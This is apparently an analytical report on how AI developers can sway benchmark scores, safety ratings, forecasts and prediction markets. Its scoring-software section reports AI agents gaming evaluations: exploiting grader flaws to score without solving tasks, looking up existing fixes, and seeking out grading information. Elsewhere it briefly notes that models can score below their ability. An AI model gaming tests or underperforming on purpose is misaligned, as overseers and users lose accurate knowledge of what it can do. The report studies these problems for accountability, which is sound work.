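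Even a suspicious pattern of votes from a company's offices wouldn't prove intent to manipulate the ranking. Employees who use their own model every day may sincerely prefer its style and vote for it without knowing which model they are judging. Strategic prompting is even harder to prove, because Hungarian speakers testing models in their own language would produce the same data as people who chose Hungarian prompts to favor one model.

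## Controlling the test: funding, early access, settings and scoring software

Visitors supply an arena's prompts and votes, but the owner of a fixed benchmark chooses the questions, decides who may see them and sets the test conditions. A developer that can influence any of these decisions can raise its score without changing its model.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of them and owns them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI has the problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch AI decided to hold back. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

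Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that OpenAI was paying. The Decoder reported that Epoch AI asked before the November announcement, but OpenAI agreed only ahead of its December announcement of the o3 model, for which it claimed a FrontierMath score of 25.2%. Epoch AI then disclosed the partnership, but not who owned the problems or could see the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that an AI company was involved, although the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that much. The full terms came out after criticism in January 2025. In reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material.

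Outsiders can't check a verbal agreement, and even if OpenAI keeps its word, having the problems and answers could let it try many settings on them and keep whichever scores best. The held-back problems were meant to expose such an advantage, but they weren't ready when OpenAI announced its score. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was accurate but said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until those problems were ready. A set of 50 problems can reveal only a large advantage, because the score of a model that solves a quarter of them has a standard error of about six points. OpenAI would also still receive the text of those 50 problems, so it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

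When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, Epoch AI measured a score of about 10%, lower than OpenAI's headline result. BusinessGhana reports that Epoch AI gave several innocent explanations for the gap, including better agent software, more computing power and a different selection of problems in OpenAI's test. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. The gap is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI misused its access.

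A later result from Tier 4, an extra-hard part of FrontierMath, is more informative. The first version of Tier 4 had 48 problems. OpenAI had access to 28, and Epoch AI held back the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, five of them from the held-back set. That is 25% of the held-back problems and 11% of those OpenAI could see. This result shows no sign that access helped, though eight is a small number and the held-back problems may have been easier.

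OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The current version, from June 2026, has 338 problems, 12 of them public. To produce it, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the earlier problems because of errors.

### Benchmark control as market power

Esposito and Zhang argue that control over benchmarks is a form of market power, because a company that funds or shapes a test can steer it towards the things its own models do well. They express this as a change in the weight of each question:

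weight = original weight + openness to influence × company's effort × fit

"Fit" indicates whether the question favours the company's models. The company gains from a better score, but influencing the organisers takes effort, so it has more reason to try when a lot depends on the score and when the organisers are easier to influence.

A small change in weights can change which model leads. Suppose model A scores 80 on coding and 60 on science, while model B scores 70 and 72. With equal weights, B leads by 71 to 70. If coding counts for 55% instead of 50%, the same scores put A ahead by 71 to 70.9.

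An organiser can change a combined score through the choice of questions, without changing the weights. Esposito and Zhang consider this choice more important than the weights, since leaving out a subject gives it a weight of zero. They also point out that a company that pays for a good independent test receives only part of the benefit, because everyone can use the results. They therefore expect the market to produce too few independent benchmarks and too many flattering ones.

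Esposito and Zhang explain the incentives convincingly, but they don't measure how often companies act on them. Nobody has shown that OpenAI picked FrontierMath problems to suit its models. Companies also don't always come first on their own tests. On Meta's internal coding benchmark, its model Muse Spark 1.2 scored 70.6% and Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 79.4%, according to Agentpedia.

### Seeing the questions first

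OpenAI can run an unreleased model on its FrontierMath problems as often as it likes and then decide whether to mention the result at launch, while a rival has to wait for Epoch AI to test its model. The unequal access to arena prompts described earlier gives the largest companies a similar advantage.

Keeping questions secret protects a test from leaks, but it makes this problem worse if a developer has them. Jain explains in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool and its own models, prefers tests built from private code. One of these is its own CursorBench, whose answers Cursor has but other companies' agents can't look up online.

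Epoch AI has chosen different terms for a newer collection of unsolved problems. According to its *FrontierMath* page, anyone can buy the software that checks solutions, and Epoch AI commits to treating all buyers equally and giving nobody exclusive access. A large company can pay the fee more easily, but its rivals can at least buy the same software.

### Settings that change a score

Even when everyone has the same questions, two runs of one model can differ in many ways:

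- More attempts help. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems (13%) in each of its two runs, but eight (17%) if a success in either run counts.
- Reasoning effort controls how much computing a model uses to think before it answers. High effort nearly doubled the score of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B in tests by SWE-rebench.
- Some products route part of the work to another model. SWE-rebench suspects that Claude Code's result suffered because it passes some steps to a smaller model.
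- A small change in the prompt can matter. Epoch AI tells models not to edit the tests that check their code, because a model that renames a function and updates the tests to match would otherwise fail.
- The company hosting an open-weight model can make mistakes. GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on a science test through two hosts and under 40% through two others, in Epoch AI's measurements reported by The Decoder.
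- More processing power and memory can prevent a task from failing. Anthropic found a six-point difference between the most and least generous hardware on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test in which models work by typing commands into a computer.

Some developers have also left out questions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems, and OpenAI used 477 of them for GPT-5, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. A model that solved 75% of those 477 would score 71.6% on the full set if it failed the other 23. The real effect is probably much smaller, because developers mostly drop problems that don't run properly on their computers. Epoch AI leaves out 16 problems for this reason and found that this changed one model's score by 0.1 points.

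The largest differences often come from the agent software, or scaffold, which gives a model its tools and instructions and manages its work over many steps. According to Epoch AI, switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared several scaffolds on GAIA, a test for general AI assistants. On the harder tasks, one Claude Opus model scored 84% with the best scaffold and 56% with the worst.

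### One model, two scores

Muse Spark 1.2 scored 82.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Meta's launch chart, according to DataNorth AI's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*. The testing company Vals AI measured 69.7%, according to its *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. The test has 89 tasks, so the gap is about 12 tasks.

The agent software is an obvious difference. Meta used its own program, Muse Code, while Vals AI ran nearly every model with Terminus 2, a program from the benchmark's makers. Willison's *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* quotes Meta's explanation that it trained the model together with Muse Code so that the two would work best as a pair.

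The table compares Vals AI's results for several models with scores obtained using other agent software. The score for Muse Spark 1.2 is Meta's, and the rest come from a leaderboard on Snorkel AI's website.

| Model | Score with other agent software | Vals AI, with Terminus 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 82.9% (Muse Code) | 69.7% | 13.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 76.2% (mini-SWE-agent) | 69.3% | 6.9 |
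| GPT-5.5 | 83.2% (Codex CLI) | 76.4% | 6.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% (Claude Code) | 80.5% | 3.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% (Codex CLI) | 87.3% | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% (Codex CLI) | 79.0% | −3.3 |

The two Muse Spark rows give a rough idea of how much Muse Code contributed. Meta's chart also listed version 1.1 at 76.2%, the leaderboard score for that model when run with mini-SWE-agent, a simple program from Princeton. From version 1.1 to 1.2, Meta's score rose by 6.7 points and Vals AI's by 0.4. About half of the 13-point gap therefore appeared when Meta switched to Muse Code and trained the model to use it.

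The other half was there before, and reasoning effort could account for much of it. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, written for the first model in the series, specifies the highest setting. For the later Muse Spark 1.3, Vals AI lists 79.0% at maximum effort and 72.3% in its ordinary entry. Hardware may also have contributed. GodelNumbering, a Hacker News commenter, quotes Meta's method for version 1.1 as allowing six processor cores and 8 GB of memory per task. By the commenter's count, none of the 89 tasks permits six cores and only eight permit that much memory. If Meta kept these limits for version 1.2, its model had an advantage that the benchmark's rules don't allow.

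Chance matters less, because the leaderboard's margins of error are two or three points either way, which could explain part of the 13-point gap but not all of it. Nobody has published runs that change one setting at a time, so exactly how much each cause contributed is unknown.

Independent results can agree closely when the agent software is the same. The leaderboard also lists Claude Fable 5 with Terminus 2 at 80.5%, the same score Vals AI reports. For GPT-5.5 with Terminus 2, the two sources differ by less than two points. But scores can differ widely even when the named agent software is the same. With Codex, GPT-5.5 scored 83.2% on the leaderboard and 57.3% at Vals AI, well below its Vals AI score with Terminus 2. Epoch AI points out that some tools also adjust the reasoning effort in ways an evaluator can't control.

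Launch announcements often combine scores from different setups in one table. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the tables that four companies published within about a week. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its own Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. Meta's higher figure for a competitor's model shows that such discrepancies don't always favor the company that published the table. Marie doesn't object to reusing published scores, but warns that a company may tune the settings for its new model and then compare its score with older or less carefully prepared results for rivals.

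### Flaws in the scoring software

A scoring harness runs a model on a test and grades the result. If the harness has a flaw, a model can receive marks for work it hasn't done.

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that an agent built to maximize its score could do well on eight influential benchmarks for AI agents without solving a single task. According to Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, it scored 100%, or very nearly, on six of them, about 98% on GAIA, and 73% on OSWorld, a test of using a desktop computer. The researchers mainly blame poor separation between the agent taking the test and the software that grades it.

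The team soon extended this work in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which audited ten benchmarks and found 219 flaws. They got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten while following each benchmark's official procedure and using only information and actions available to a model during the test. On four benchmarks without fundamental design faults, automated repairs reduced the share of vulnerable tasks from nearly all to under 10%.

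These studies show what scores are possible, not that any company's published score is false. The auditing software also analyzed each benchmark's code beforehand, which a model taking a test normally can't do. But a developer could, and wouldn't need anyone's permission for a public benchmark.

A developer can also benefit from a grading flaw without knowing about it. During reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Suppose ten out of 100 attempts solve the task and another ten exploit a weakness in the grading. All twenty receive full marks, so training makes both kinds of behaviour more likely. If the same shortcut works on many tasks while each task requires a different genuine solution, the model's use of the shortcut may grow faster. The developer then sees scores rise and may assume that its model has become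 more capable.

Cursor's experiment suggests that such gains are large on some current tests. Jain used an AI auditor to read 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 at maximum effort on SWE-bench Pro, a harder programming test. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model found the existing fix instead of working out its own. Cursor then blocked the main ways of finding published answers and ran the test again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

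The stricter conditions also changed the models' ranking. Jain lists 18 combinations of model and reasoning effort on a related test in several programming languages. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, dropped from ninth place to last, while Opus 4.6 at maximum effort rose from fifteenth to eighth. The finding is more credible because Cursor had little to gain from publishing it. However, the size of the effect depends on the prompt, as models looked for existing answers more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

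In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that OpenAI agents had sought out grading information during an evaluation the month before. The organisers of Terminal-Bench treat this kind of behaviour by a model differently from cheating by the people who submit it. They give a model zero for any attempt in which it exploits a loophole, but remove the whole submission if the people who submitted it cheated.

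### Do developers know best how to run their own models?

Developers have a reasonable case for choosing their own settings, because an outsider can easily run a model badly and get a score that reflects the outsider's mistakes. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its agent software, test environments and limits for SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI abandoned the same month (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Scores improved significantly, so the earlier independent results had understated what the models could do. On *SWE-Test* (2026), a test of finding security flaws, Kimi-K2.6 scored 16.7% with its developer's agent software and 3.7% with Terminus 2. The corresponding scores for Qwen3.7-Max were 13.3% and zero.

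Using the same software for every model may also be unfair. In the GAIA experiment, the effect of each agent program depended on the model and the difficulty of the tasks. Terminus 2 may suit some models better than others.

A developer's setting is a fair measure if customers can buy the same combination, the developer chose the settings without using the test questions, and the run stayed within the test's limits. Someone who plans to use Muse Spark inside Muse Code has good reason to prefer a score for that pair, if the effort and hardware match what customers get. The score is much less useful to a company that wants to put the model into its own software. According to *DCAS* (2026), most published scores for coding agents come from a single agent program, usually the one the developer used in training, and performance drops when the program changes.

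The defence is weaker when a developer keeps adjusting the software until the score improves. Epoch AI warns that customising the software for each model risks fitting it to the test. Extra hardware or attempts would help most models, so using them doesn't depend on knowing the model well. Terminal-Bench addressed the hardware problem in version 4.0 by setting limits high enough not to affect the final scores.

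Scores in a ranking also have to be comparable. Muse Spark 1.2 scores 82.9% and GPT-5.5 scores 83.2% when each uses its own company's agent software. When Vals AI runs both with Terminus 2, GPT-5.5 leads by almost seven points. But a table that combines Meta's own figure for Muse Spark with Vals AI's figure for GPT-5.5 would put Muse Spark more than six points ahead. Replacing Vals AI's score for Muse Spark with Meta's would raise the model's average across ten tests by 1.3 points, enough to change the order of models that are close together.

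Some organisers avoid such mixtures by running every model themselves in the same way. The Center for AI Safety does this with Terminus 2, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Epoch AI notes that the coding benchmark DeepSWE uses mini-SWE-agent and states the reasoning effort for each score. A developer can still publish a second score with its own software. Even one additional run with different agent software, which *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* recommends, would show whether a model's lead depends on the setup.

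## Safety ratings and forecasts that rest on one developer's disclosures

Vals AI could check Meta's score for Muse Spark by rerunning the test, but nobody outside Anthropic can similarly check the company's records of how fast its research is progressing. People who forecast AI progress and experts who grade companies on safety rely heavily on what developers choose to tell them, so one disclosure can move many of their estimates in the same direction.

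### A hundred forecasters with the same evidence

Averaging improves a forecast because errors in different directions partly cancel out. Suppose each forecaster's error has a shared part, which comes from evidence the whole panel uses, and a part of the forecaster's own. As the panel grows, the individual parts average out towards zero, but the shared part stays the same size. If all the errors have the same variance σ² (the square of their typical size) and every pair has the same correlation ρ, then for n forecasts

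variance of the mean = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

In this simple model, ρ is the fraction of the error variance that comes from the shared part. With ρ = 0.5 and n = 100, the variance of the mean is 0.505σ². The mean of two forecasts with independent errors has a variance of 0.5σ², so averaging the hundred forecasts is about as accurate as averaging two independent ones. If each forecaster is typically wrong by ten percentage points, the mean of a hundred forecasts is typically wrong by about seven points when the correlation is 0.5, compared with one point when the errors are independent.

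A panel of n forecasters whose errors have correlation ρ does as well as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. The last column of the table sets n to the size of the expert panel described earlier, whose true correlation is unknown.

| Correlation | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | 339 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 339 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
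| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Replacing the mean with a median or a trimmed mean doesn't correct an error that all the forecasters share, because those methods only reduce the effect of outliers. On a panel of 100, one dishonest forecast that is 50 points too high raises the mean by half a point. A misleading disclosure that makes every forecast five points too high raises both the mean and the median by five points.

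### From Anthropic's records to a forecast

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development (R&D). It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, staff surveys, counts of code written and data on training efficiency. METR also held about 15 interviews. It worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data and ran analyses for the project. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. A November post by the blogger thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's account of its evidence at length.

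METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main evidence METR could publish is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic calculates. Since October 2025 this index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but called that number very uncertain.

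METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions freely and disclose that they depended on removed material. METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement far more than is ideal, according to uncutnews.ch's German translation of its text, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit the evidence together, so another team with the same data might have arrived at a different number.

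Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This reason is plausible and would apply whether the hidden evidence made the estimate look stronger or weaker.

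Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calls METR's report the single biggest source of evidence for the change. The group focuses on the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", which is roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, previously gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will probably happen in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

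They turned METR's estimates into a single input, a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI. The figure agrees with a simple calculation that attributes 80% of a doubling to AI on a multiplicative scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. The same calculation gives 1.2 for METR's low value of 1.3 and 2.4 for its high value of 3, a wide range for an input that affects the result so much. Even Kokotajlo's version of their earlier model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 at less than 4%.

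Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate the date. Four of them are:

| Method | Predicted arrival | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 | METR's estimate of the current rate |
| Extend the trend in how much AI speeds up people's work | Mid-2028 | Self-reports |
| Extend the trend in Anthropic's automation of research tasks | Late 2027 | A graph shared by Anthropic |
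| Keep only the runs of the existing model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | METR's estimate |

Three of the four clearly depend on Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. METR warns that Anthropic's index focuses on tasks with easily verified results, so it may exaggerate progress. If it does, both forecasts that use METR's estimate are probably too early.

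Lifland and colleagues relied on METR, which relied on Anthropic. This reliance does not show manipulation. Nobody has shown that Anthropic gave METR false data or chose its redactions to influence forecasts, and each group said openly where its evidence came from. Anthropic's motives would also be hard to guess. It was about to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was calling for slower AI development, so either a high or a low figure could have served some purpose.

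thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes many people reconsidering their forecasts after reading METR's report, but objects that statements from Anthropic and OpenAI had already supported the same change. A forecaster who had taken those statements seriously should react less to the report, because it repeats some of the same information. thezvi also puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, so people with the same evidence don't necessarily make the same forecast.

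Some evidence of faster progress comes from outside Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong signs of acceleration on three of four capability measures. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The finding makes it more believable that progress can speed up, but it doesn't show how much AI was contributing to Anthropic's research by October.

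### What Anthropic had reported in August

Anthropic had already said in a risk report that August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that they no longer registered improvements in the models.

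METR read Anthropic's public report, a private version and other internal data. It found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR could not give its more detailed estimates because of Anthropic's redactions, so readers can't tell how large the understatement was.

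The two reports' figures measure different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the size of the understatement. Anthropic's August statement compared research with AI to research without it. METR's doubling compares models' recent improvement with their earlier improvement, and it describes October. METR's criticism of the August report is a separate finding about the earlier period. It doesn't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, and the company's weakening tests offer a partial explanation.

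The estimate also depends on which models are in the data. Infobae reports that Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. With released models alone, thezvi argues, one could still have believed in a single jump with no lasting change in speed. A developer can therefore affect outside estimates of its progress by deciding when to release a model, even if it publishes accurate scores for every model it releases.

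### Forecasts built on a staff survey

Forecasters without METR's access have had to rely on a few published numbers. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers produced on average eight times as much code as before the company introduced coding agents. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that the model Mythos Preview had raised their output fourfold. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

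In July, METR (2026) tried to work out from the code figure how much more productive Anthropic's researchers had become. One of its formulas, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas production function, is

researcher productivity = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before they had AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, productivity rises 2.83 times. Other formulas gave between 2.33 and 2.91, so the choice among them made only a modest difference.

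The meaning of the eightfold figure matters more. If AI writes twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold and the formula gives 2. If the real increase is only twofold, the formula gives 1.4. METR lists wordier code among the reasons for doubt, and says that Anthropic's internal data could at least partly settle such questions. Until those questions are settled, outsiders can do little to correct an error in the eightfold figure by improving their models, because they all start from it.

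A staff survey can have just as much influence. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a forecaster says they would radically shorten their timelines if the fourfold gain were real, and asks Anthropic what the survey question was and how long staff spent answering it. METR (2026) thought a survey in Anthropic's February risk report gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

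The October figures show how far self-reported productivity gains can exceed the increase in a company's overall pace of progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Employees had put little effort into them, and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. Using 12 as the increase in the company's pace of progress would have given a figure six times METR's central estimate.

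### How a rating treats answers and silence

Safety ratings have a similar weakness, because the graders usually read the same evidence about each company. One example is the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. For the summer 2025 edition, the institute gathered evidence on 33 indicators for seven companies. A panel of independent experts gave each company letter grades in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing.

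Some of the evidence came from outside tests, such as HELM's safety benchmark. Much of the rest came from the companies' own published policies, test reports, and answers to a questionnaire on subjects such as whistleblower protection. Companies that did not answer the questionnaire were still graded on public information. But taking part was one of the 33 indicators, so not answering could lower a company's grade directly and also leave the experts with less evidence in its favor.

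One answer from a company can noticeably change its overall grade. Suppose the six areas count equally and a full letter is worth one point, with 0.3 points between C and C+. If a company describes a new policy and every expert raises its grade in one area from C to B, its average rises by 0.17 points, about half the distance from C to C+. If the policy is relevant to two areas, the average rises by 0.33 points, enough to raise a C to a C+. If only one of six experts believes the answer, the gain from one area shrinks to 0.03 points. Using several experts therefore protects the rating when they judge an answer differently, but it may not help if the answer is false and none of them can check it.

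Where the law doesn't prescribe a test for a dangerous capability, a developer can decide whether to run one, which version of the model to use, how hard to try to draw out the capability, and whether to publish the result. A safety rating therefore depends partly on how it treats missing results. In an invented example, a company has safety scores of 90, 85, 80, 60 and 40 on five tests, where higher is safer, and considers withholding the lowest two.

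| Treatment of missing results | Average if it reports all five | Average if it withholds two |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 71 | 85 |
| Count each as zero | 71 | 51 |
| Count each as 50 | 71 | 71 |

Ignoring missing results rewards the company for hiding its bad ones. Counting them as zero removes that incentive but punishes a small developer that couldn't afford a test, and it may encourage companies to run an easy version just to have something to report. If missing results are filled in with the middle value of 50, a company gains only by withholding scores below 50. Hiding just the score of 40 would raise its average to 73.

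Even a published result may be misleading, because a model can be made to score below its ability, and an outside evaluator may need the developer's help to rule this out. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements of GPT-5's capabilities were not misleading. Anyone who uses METR's result in a rating therefore also relies on OpenAI's statements.

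### Employees on forecasting panels

A developer's employees can also enter forecasts, on an expert panel or on Metaculus. Organisers can ask members to name their employer, but other ties matter too. A former employee may still own shares, and an academic may need a company's permission to study its models. METR, for instance, is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, as KSL reports. METR still criticised Anthropic's August report.

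Evidence that affiliation changes people's estimates is thin. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked participants how AI tools had changed the value of their work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question, and METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group. METR suspects its staff had in mind earlier findings of a gap between how productive people feel with AI and how productive they are. But the groups may also do different work, and the finding concerns people's own productivity, not when AI will reach a milestone. The survey is at most weak evidence that colleagues can share a way of judging AI.

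A public prediction by a company's leader could move a panel much further than a few employees. Suppose each member adjusts part of the way towards the leader's date:

new forecast = (1 − w) × own forecast + w × leader's prediction

Five members of a panel expect a milestone in 2031, 2033, 2035, 2037 and 2039. A leader then predicts 2028, and each member revises their forecast, giving the leader's date a weight of w = 0.25. The mean and the median both move from 2035 to early 2033, and the gap between the earliest and latest forecasts shrinks from eight years to six. The panel now looks more certain, although its members have learned only what the leader thinks.

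This kind of herding is difficult to prove in real data. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI has said it is making strong progress towards a model that can do AI research by March 2028. If forecasters shorten their timelines after such a statement, they may be following the company or reacting to a new model released the same month. Collecting forecasts just before and after the statement would help, but only if no other important news arrives in between.

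### Should insiders count for less?

Insiders are often the best-informed people on a panel, and leaving them out could make its forecast worse. McCandlish points out that most research happens inside the leading companies, where outsiders can't easily see how fast it is going. The events of 2026 support him. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the outside researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. People inside the companies had been warning in public that progress was fast. The comparison is slightly circular because METR's later estimate also rests on Anthropic's data, but METR checked those data and had no obvious reason to want a high number.

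An insider's knowledge is also different from a company's official position. Anthropic's August report was more conservative than METR thought the evidence justified, so a panel that used only official statements would have missed information that some employees had. Employees who can forecast freely and anonymously may contribute more than their company's publications do. But if the company coordinates their answers, the panel in effect counts its official position several times.

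Organisers can handle this by publishing the result with and without insiders. Suppose 15 outsiders give an event an average probability of 20% and five employees of one company give it 60%. The combined mean is 30%, and a reader who sees all three numbers can tell that the employees raised it from 20%. The gap doesn't show who is right, but once enough questions have resolved, the organiser can check whether the employees' forecasts were more accurate and decide how much weight to give them.

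This comparison misses the influence that reaches outsiders through disclosures, as happened with the AI Futures Project. Detecting that influence would require forecasters to state what evidence they used. METR does something similar in its reviews. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark each place where non-public evidence informed its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

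On a forecasting panel, such labels would let an organiser group members by their main source and recalculate the result without each group in turn. The organiser could also see whether recruiting more people adds anything. If a hundred forecasters rely on the same evidence and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about two independent forecasters. If they instead form four groups of 25 that rely on unrelated evidence, with the same correlation within each group, they are worth nearly eight.

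However, the labels have to record the original source. For the speed of research at Anthropic, citations of METR, the AI Futures Project and Anthropic's graph belong in the same group, even though they appear to be three sources.

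## Prediction markets on AI: trading, inside information and control of the outcome

Forecasters in a prediction market bet money on their estimates, so anyone who thinks the others rely too heavily on one company's figures can bet against them. A developer or its staff can trade to make an event look more or less likely, trade on information that isn't public yet, or change the outcome the contract is about.

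### What it costs to push a price

Someone who puts the chance of an event at 30% expects to gain by buying Yes shares for less than 30 cents, or No shares (which pay out if the event doesn't happen) when Yes costs more than that. The price settles where the buying on the two sides balances, and it can be a good estimate of the probability. On Manifold, a site where users bet with a play currency called mana, markets priced near 40% had resolved Yes about 40% of the time, according to Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*

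The balance depends on money as well as opinion, so a trader with enough money can move it. On an exchange where traders post their own offers, a manipulator has to buy every share on offer between the current price and the target. Other markets use an automated market maker, software that always quotes a price and raises it as people buy. One formula for this is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson devised. Under it, pushing up the Yes price costs

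cost = b × ln((1 − old price) / (1 − new price))

and the trader receives

Yes shares = b × ln(new odds / old odds)

where ln is the natural logarithm, the odds are those implied by the price, and b is the liquidity parameter. The larger b is, the more shares it takes to move the price. With b = 1,000, moving the price from 20% to 50% costs 1,000 × ln(0.8/0.5), or about 470 units of currency, and buys 1,386 shares. If 20% was right, those shares pay out 277 units on average, so the expected loss is about 193.

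| Price moved from 20% to | Yes shares bought | Cost | Expected loss if 20% was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 288 | 65 | 7 |
| 50% | 1,386 | 470 | 193 |
| 90% | 3,584 | 2,079 | 1,363 |

Small pushes are very cheap. A move of 30 points loses more than 27 times as much as a move of five. All the amounts grow in proportion to b, so an operator can make manipulation more expensive by choosing a larger b. But the operator covers the market maker's losses, which can reach b × ln 2 (693 units here) in a market that opens at 50%.

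The result of the purchase depends on who makes it. In the next table, the public evidence supports a probability of 20%, and the trader spends 470 units to move the price to 50%.

| Trader | Average result | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Has no special knowledge and wants a higher price | Loses 193 | Less accurate |
| Knows that the event will happen | Gains 916 | More accurate |
| Can make the event happen, and does | Gains 916, minus the cost of doing so | Correct, but only because the trader changed the event |

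### Why a manipulator may attract better traders

Other traders can win what a manipulator loses. Once the price is at 50%, a trader who knows the correct probability is 20% can buy 1,386 No shares for 916 units, which returns the price to 20%. The shares pay 1,109 units on average, for an average profit of 193 units.

Hanson and Ryan Oprea modeled this in a 2009 paper, *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*. In the model, traders know that someone may be distorting the price but are unsure in which direction. The distortion makes good information more profitable, so traders do more research, and the price can be more accurate on average than without the manipulator.

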